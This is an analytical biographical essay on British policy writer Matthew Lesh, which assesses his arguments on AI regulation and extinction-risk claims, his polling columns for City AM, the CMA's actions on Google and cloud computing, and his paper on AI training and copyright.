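He had also discussed the subject with Adam Thierer on 5 May, in the Institute of Economic Affairs podcast episode *Should we regulate AI?* Lesh and his ASI co-authors had taken the term "permissionless innovation" from Thierer, an American researcher. The two men considered whether heavy-handed regulation could harm the industry and hold back later inventions.

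At the end of that month, more than 350 researchers and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Lesh replied within days in a City AM column, which the IEA promoted as "Death by AI: a regulatory sham".

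Lesh began *we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously* with benefits he thought were already visible. ChatGPT had identified a blood condition in a dog after vets had missed it. One study had found its written medical advice better and more empathetic than doctors' advice, and surgery involving AI had allowed a paralysed man to walk again. He expected new medicines and higher productivity to follow. These benefits don't contradict the extinction statement, because a useful technology can also be dangerous, and several signatories were building AI because they expected such benefits. But delaying AI would also delay its benefits, a part of Lesh's argument that the statement omitted.

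He then claimed that there was a lack of plausible scenarios in which a computer system could end humanity. A single sentence could not provide one. Some people who worried about AI agreed with him, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

Not all the signatories had the Terminator in mind, though Lesh's column implied they did. Durrani (2023), in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*, reported that the astronomer Martin Rees later said a takeover by a superintelligent machine was not his main concern. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he had signed the statement because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker compromise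 every system of the same kind. Such an attack could plausibly cause a catastrophe, though one far short of extinction. Schneier concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Lesh also called the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war "perhaps a mistaken" one, because governments don't seem to take those risks very seriously either. This criticism of governments has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

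His argument about regulation was better developed. Microsoft had suggested licences for building AI models, with advance notice to the authorities, risk assessments and testing. Lesh predicted that a product like ChatGPT would spend months or years waiting for approval, while established companies formed cosy relationships with the regulator and start-ups struggled with the costs. He also rejected the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others had requested in an open letter, arguing that developers would go underground in the West while China and Russia caught up. The letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but Lesh described it as a request to pause all AI development.

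In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned in a speech on AI safety that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system. He also said he would not rush to regulate, which Lesh welcomed. Lesh argued in the Institute of Economic Affairs' response that precautionary overregulation could damage foreign investment and leave Britain "an AI backwater". He gave no evidence specific to AI. The closest support in his earlier work was the research on the EU's data protection law, which applied to companies of every size.

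In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed something narrower, a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI. Very few start-ups build such systems, so most would avoid the costs that worried Lesh. He had asked for the Online Safety Bill to cover only the biggest platforms, for much the same reason. His objection still has some force for a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, and for Google DeepMind, whose presence in Britain he counted as a national advantage.

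Regulating the developers could even help smaller businesses. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that having one regulator oversee the design of the underlying models can reduce the overall regulatory burden. At present, responsibility falls on those who use a model, although they had no part in designing it. The burden would fall only if the government removed some existing requirements when it added new ones.

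Lesh supported some safety measures. In the column he wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws and developers to build safety features into their products, and he praised the government's plan to rely on existing regulators. In October he accepted that safety measures would be necessary "to tackle specific problems as they arise". This approach is reasonable for biased hiring software or a faulty medical tool, because a regulator can find the fault, compensate the victims and change the rules.

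Lesh's approach is much less convincing for the risks the signatories had in mind, since nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. Preparing late does harm even in a pandemic, as he knew from his own paper on Covid testing. His approach works only if there is enough warning of serious dangers. Schneier thought there would be, and expected to see new security risks "coming long before they get here". The GovAI researchers were less willing to wait, and also recommended defences against the misuse of AI tools for biological design.

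British law has stayed close to what Lesh wanted. Sunak's government set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks but did not regulate the development of advanced models. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate it, and that December the government was working on a bill, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2026, Britain still regulated only the use of AI, through general laws such as those on data protection, product safety and equality. Companies had agreed to test their most advanced models before release, but Ritchie was still asking the government to make them keep that promise.

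## Freshwater Strategy and political polling, since 2024

On 20 August 2024 Freshwater Strategy announced that it had hired Lesh as country manager for a new office in Mayfair, London, due to open on 9 September. Nicholas Nogarotto, a director of the firm who had already built a business in Britain, would lead the expansion with him. The firm hoped to benefit from growing trade and investment between Australia and Britain in sectors including energy, critical minerals, infrastructure and sport. Guido Fawkes described Lesh's departure from the IEA as a move "out of wonkery".

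The firm sells opinion research and advice to clients who want an advantage in business or politics. It offers to shape opinion, manage risk and find opportunities. A consultancy works on a client's problem for a fee, and the client often keeps the results private, whereas a think tank usually chooses its own subjects and publishes its conclusions. Lesh's published work since 2024 may therefore be only a small part of what he does.

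He kept his ties with the think tanks. On 23 October 2024, six weeks after the London office was due to open, the IEA published an online article by him and Len Shackleton on what the government's impact assessment of its Employment Rights Bill had missed. He became a public policy fellow of the IEA and is also a fellow of the ASI and the IPA, according to the author's note on a paper he wrote in 2025.

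In late 2024 the author pages of the IEA and the Institute for Economic Studies Europe still listed his old job as the IEA's director of public policy and communications. The Adam Smith Institute lists his current job correctly but gives his former IEA title as head of public policy, omitting his later promotion. When Tom Clougherty stepped down as the IEA's executive director, Guido Fawkes again listed Lesh among the possible successors, but he stayed at Freshwater. ITIF's profile still listed him there in July 2026.

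### The City AM poll

City AM and Freshwater Strategy have published a monthly poll of British voters since January 2025. It covers voting intention, the issues voters care about most, their preferred prime minister and their opinions of leading politicians. The newspaper reports the results, and Lesh usually writes a column interpreting them.

In the first poll, Freshwater Strategy found that 72 per cent of voters thought Britain was going in the wrong direction, including 53 per cent of those who had voted Labour at the general election six months earlier. By July 2025, according to a column listed on Lesh's City AM author page, 32 per cent of Labour's voters regretted their vote, compared with 15 per cent of voters overall. In November, City AM reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's net approval rating (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) had fallen to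 -45, the lowest since the poll began. It fell to -47 in December.

Lesh's May 2026 column, *Local elections were a death knell for two-party politics*, followed heavy Labour losses. Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, had 29 per cent support nationally, the Conservatives 20 per cent and Labour 18 per cent. Among voters, 63 per cent thought Starmer should go and 30 per cent wanted him to stay.

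Freshwater publishes the sample size, fieldwork dates and method of each City AM poll in a separate document. Freshwater Strategy's *Methodology Statement* (2023), for a poll in New South Wales, shows how the firm has worked there, although its British method may differ. The firm surveyed 1,100 people from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the electorate by gender, age, education, area and past vote. Weighting reduces precision because some respondents count for more than others, and the firm calculated that its sample was equivalent to about 858 people chosen at random, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. In a poll of that size, chance would be much less likely to produce Reform's nine-point lead than the Conservatives' two-point lead over Labour.

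In the May 2026 column, Lesh reported that 64 per cent of voters wanted the government to tax and spend less and to reduce borrowing, even if that meant less investment in public services and infrastructure. He took this as a warning to any new Labour leader who planned to abandon the fiscal rules. The question mentioned this drawback, but the option combined lower taxes, lower spending and less borrowing, so someone who wanted only one of the three might still have chosen it.

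In a February 2025 poll, Freshwater Strategy found that seven in ten voters wanted the government to put economic growth ahead of net zero, the target for ending Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions. This finding has a similar problem, because a voter can rank growth first and still support the target.

Lesh also writes columns for City AM that argue his own case without relying on the poll. On 7 February 2025 he welcomed the removal of the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and criticised the regulator for being too ready to block mergers. On 19 April he argued that the minimum wage, which had risen from £3.60 to £12.21 in 26 years, was hurting employment. He wrote about the CMA again that summer.

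### Google, cloud computing and the CMA

In August 2025 the CMA was close to giving Google's search business strategic market status, which would let it set rules for how Google treated users and other businesses. Lesh objected in *CMA's Google crackdown will put the UK's AI revolution on hold*, published on 13 August.

He began with companies that had once looked unbeatable. In November 2007, months after Apple announced the iPhone, Forbes put Nokia on its cover and asked whether anyone could catch it. Commentators expected Myspace to keep its lead because a social network becomes more useful as more people join, but Facebook overtook it. European regulators worried that Microsoft would control web browsing by including Internet Explorer with Windows, but users moved to Firefox and then Chrome. Lesh concluded that competition from new technology can displace a dominant company before a regulator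 needs to act.

These examples show that dominance can end, but Lesh chose three companies that lost it. Google has led the search market for about two decades and handles more than 90 per cent of British searches, which was central to the CMA's case. Internet Explorer is also an awkward example, because its decline was not a case of the market working alone. In 2009 Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to offer Windows users a choice of browsers. Firefox was already gaining users by then, so the intervention does not explain the whole decline.

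Lesh also argued that AI chatbots now posed an "existential threat" to Google, the strongest competition it had faced in decades. He thought it ironic that the CMA was acting then. Google had warned that British users might lose early access to new features. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had already delayed AI tools in the European Union because of uncertainty about the rules there, which suggests that the warning was credible.

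The CMA went ahead with the designation on 10 October 2025. The law required it to look at least five years ahead, so it could not ignore chatbots. It included the AI summaries in Google's search results but left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, for the time being. The designation was not a finding of wrongdoing and imposed no rules by itself. In January 2026 the CMA proposed the first rules, which would require Google to rank results fairly, make it easier for people to choose another search engine, and let publishers keep their material out of its AI summaries.

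Chatbots compete with Google for many questions, and Lesh was right that a regulator can misjudge a changing market. But if the CMA waited and the competition proved weaker than he expected, advertisers and publishers would remain dependent on Google in the meantime. Acting only after an abuse, as Lesh had proposed for broadband providers in *Expanding the Web*, can also be slow. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping results in 2010 and decided it in 2017.

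He made a similar argument about cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing power and storage from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The CMA had just finished an inquiry into that market, and its concerns included the cost of switching providers and software licensing terms. Lesh wrote that Ofcom had referred the market to the CMA in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and that the findings rested on "a pre-AI snapshot". Providers had since spent billions on data centres and specialised chips, and customers increasingly chose between them on the quality of their AI services.

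The dates do not support him. Ofcom announced its study of the market in September 2022 but referred the market to the CMA in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. The CMA then investigated until the summer of 2025, during the AI boom. He also listed "deep integrations" among what now mattered to customers. A company that builds its software around one provider's AI tools may find it harder to leave that provider, so the boom could make switching costs more important.

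Lesh's final concern was investment. He thought intervention based on outdated assumptions would send "a worrying signal" to companies deciding where to build AI infrastructure. He wanted the government to reform the CMA's new digital powers, which he said allowed it to intervene early, on weaker evidence and with limited accountability. He did not name a company that had changed its plans or estimate how much investment was at risk, though one can reasonably expect investors to care about regulation. The CMA has since opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software.

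City AM's note under the column listed Lesh's post at Freshwater and his IEA fellowship, but no clients. Freshwater Strategy (2026) has named one client with an interest in technology regulation, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Google and Amazon. Freshwater published its work for CCIA in February 2026, six months after the column. This does not show that CCIA was a client in August 2025, or that Lesh wrote the column on anyone else's behalf.

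### *Permission to Learn*

Lesh's longest piece on AI is *Permission to Learn*, a paper on copyright that he wrote for the centre-right think tank Onward. It appeared in late 2025, and Freshwater Strategy's *UK AI at Risk* (2025) announced it on 4 December. In 2023 he had mainly argued against new rules for AI, but in this paper he argued for changing an existing one.

Developers train AI models on vast quantities of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright, and usually download copies, at least temporarily. British law allows some temporary copying. It also allows "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections of material, for non-commercial research, but it has no clear exemption for commercial training. Lesh acknowledged that legal experts disagree about whether the rule on temporary copies covers commercial training. He argued that this uncertainty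 drives developers abroad, including London-based Stability AI, which trains its models entirely outside Britain.

In December 2024 the government had set out four options:

- leave the law alone;
- require developers to get permission, usually by buying a licence;
- allow training on any material to which they have lawful access;
- allow training unless the copyright owner opts out.

Lesh preferred the third, which he compared to the law in Japan and Singapore. He would accept an opt-out if it used simple existing tools such as robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid. He opposed making developers publish every web address they had used, because he thought the list would be expensive, expose trade secrets and fail to show which works had influenced a model.

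Lesh argued on principle that a model learns from works without reproducing them. A doctoral student may read thousands of texts and write something new without infringing copyright, and Lesh saw no reason why learning should become unlawful because a machine does more of it. He wanted the law to judge what a model produces instead of what goes into it. The High Court gave this argument some support in November 2025, when it largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI and held that the company's model did not store copies of Getty's pictures. In his paper, Lesh had treated the case as undecided and warned that British users might lose access to leading AI tools if Getty won.

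However, a student normally reads a bought or borrowed copy. Lesh quoted an American judge who ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train its models on published books, but he left out the judge's finding that the company had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. Lesh also claimed that AI output does not replace the original work, so anyone who wants to read a news article must still go to the publisher. That is plausible for a novel but much less so for news, because a reader who gets the facts from a summary may have no reason to open the article. Publishers wanted control over Google's AI summaries partly for this reason.

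He was more persuasive on the practical difficulties of licensing. A large model draws on billions of sources, including old blogs whose owners nobody can find, and each work adds very little to the result. If Britain alone required a licence for all of it, developers could keep training elsewhere and British authors would receive nothing.

His preferred reform might not bring AI training to Britain. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Government's proposed 'opt-out' model for training AI* (2025), by Cambridge researchers, found no proof that changing copyright law would increase investment. Lesh's own paper notes two obstacles that a copyright exemption would not remove: Britain has the highest industrial electricity prices in the developed world, and planning rules hold back data centres. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government has since promised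 not to reform the law until it is confident that the changes would help both the economy and British citizens.

Two months after announcing Lesh's paper, Freshwater published its poll for CCIA on the same subject. According to CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), 68 per cent of voters had used AI assistants. Supporters of letting AI models learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among AI users. The examples given were websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images, so the result is little evidence of views on books or recorded music. A majority also said it would be concerning if Britain regulated AI more than other countries, "potentially slowing innovation" and driving companies away. If respondents saw that wording, it gave them a reason to be concerned before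 they answered. Neither CCIA's release nor Freshwater's mentions Lesh, and his paper does not name a sponsor.

On 24 February 2026 Lesh took part in an online panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) called "Challenging the Arguments Behind Youth Social Media Bans". The panel discussed the international movement to keep young people off social media, the drawbacks of such bans and possible alternatives. Lesh was returning to the protection of children online, a central issue in the debate over the Online Safety Bill.
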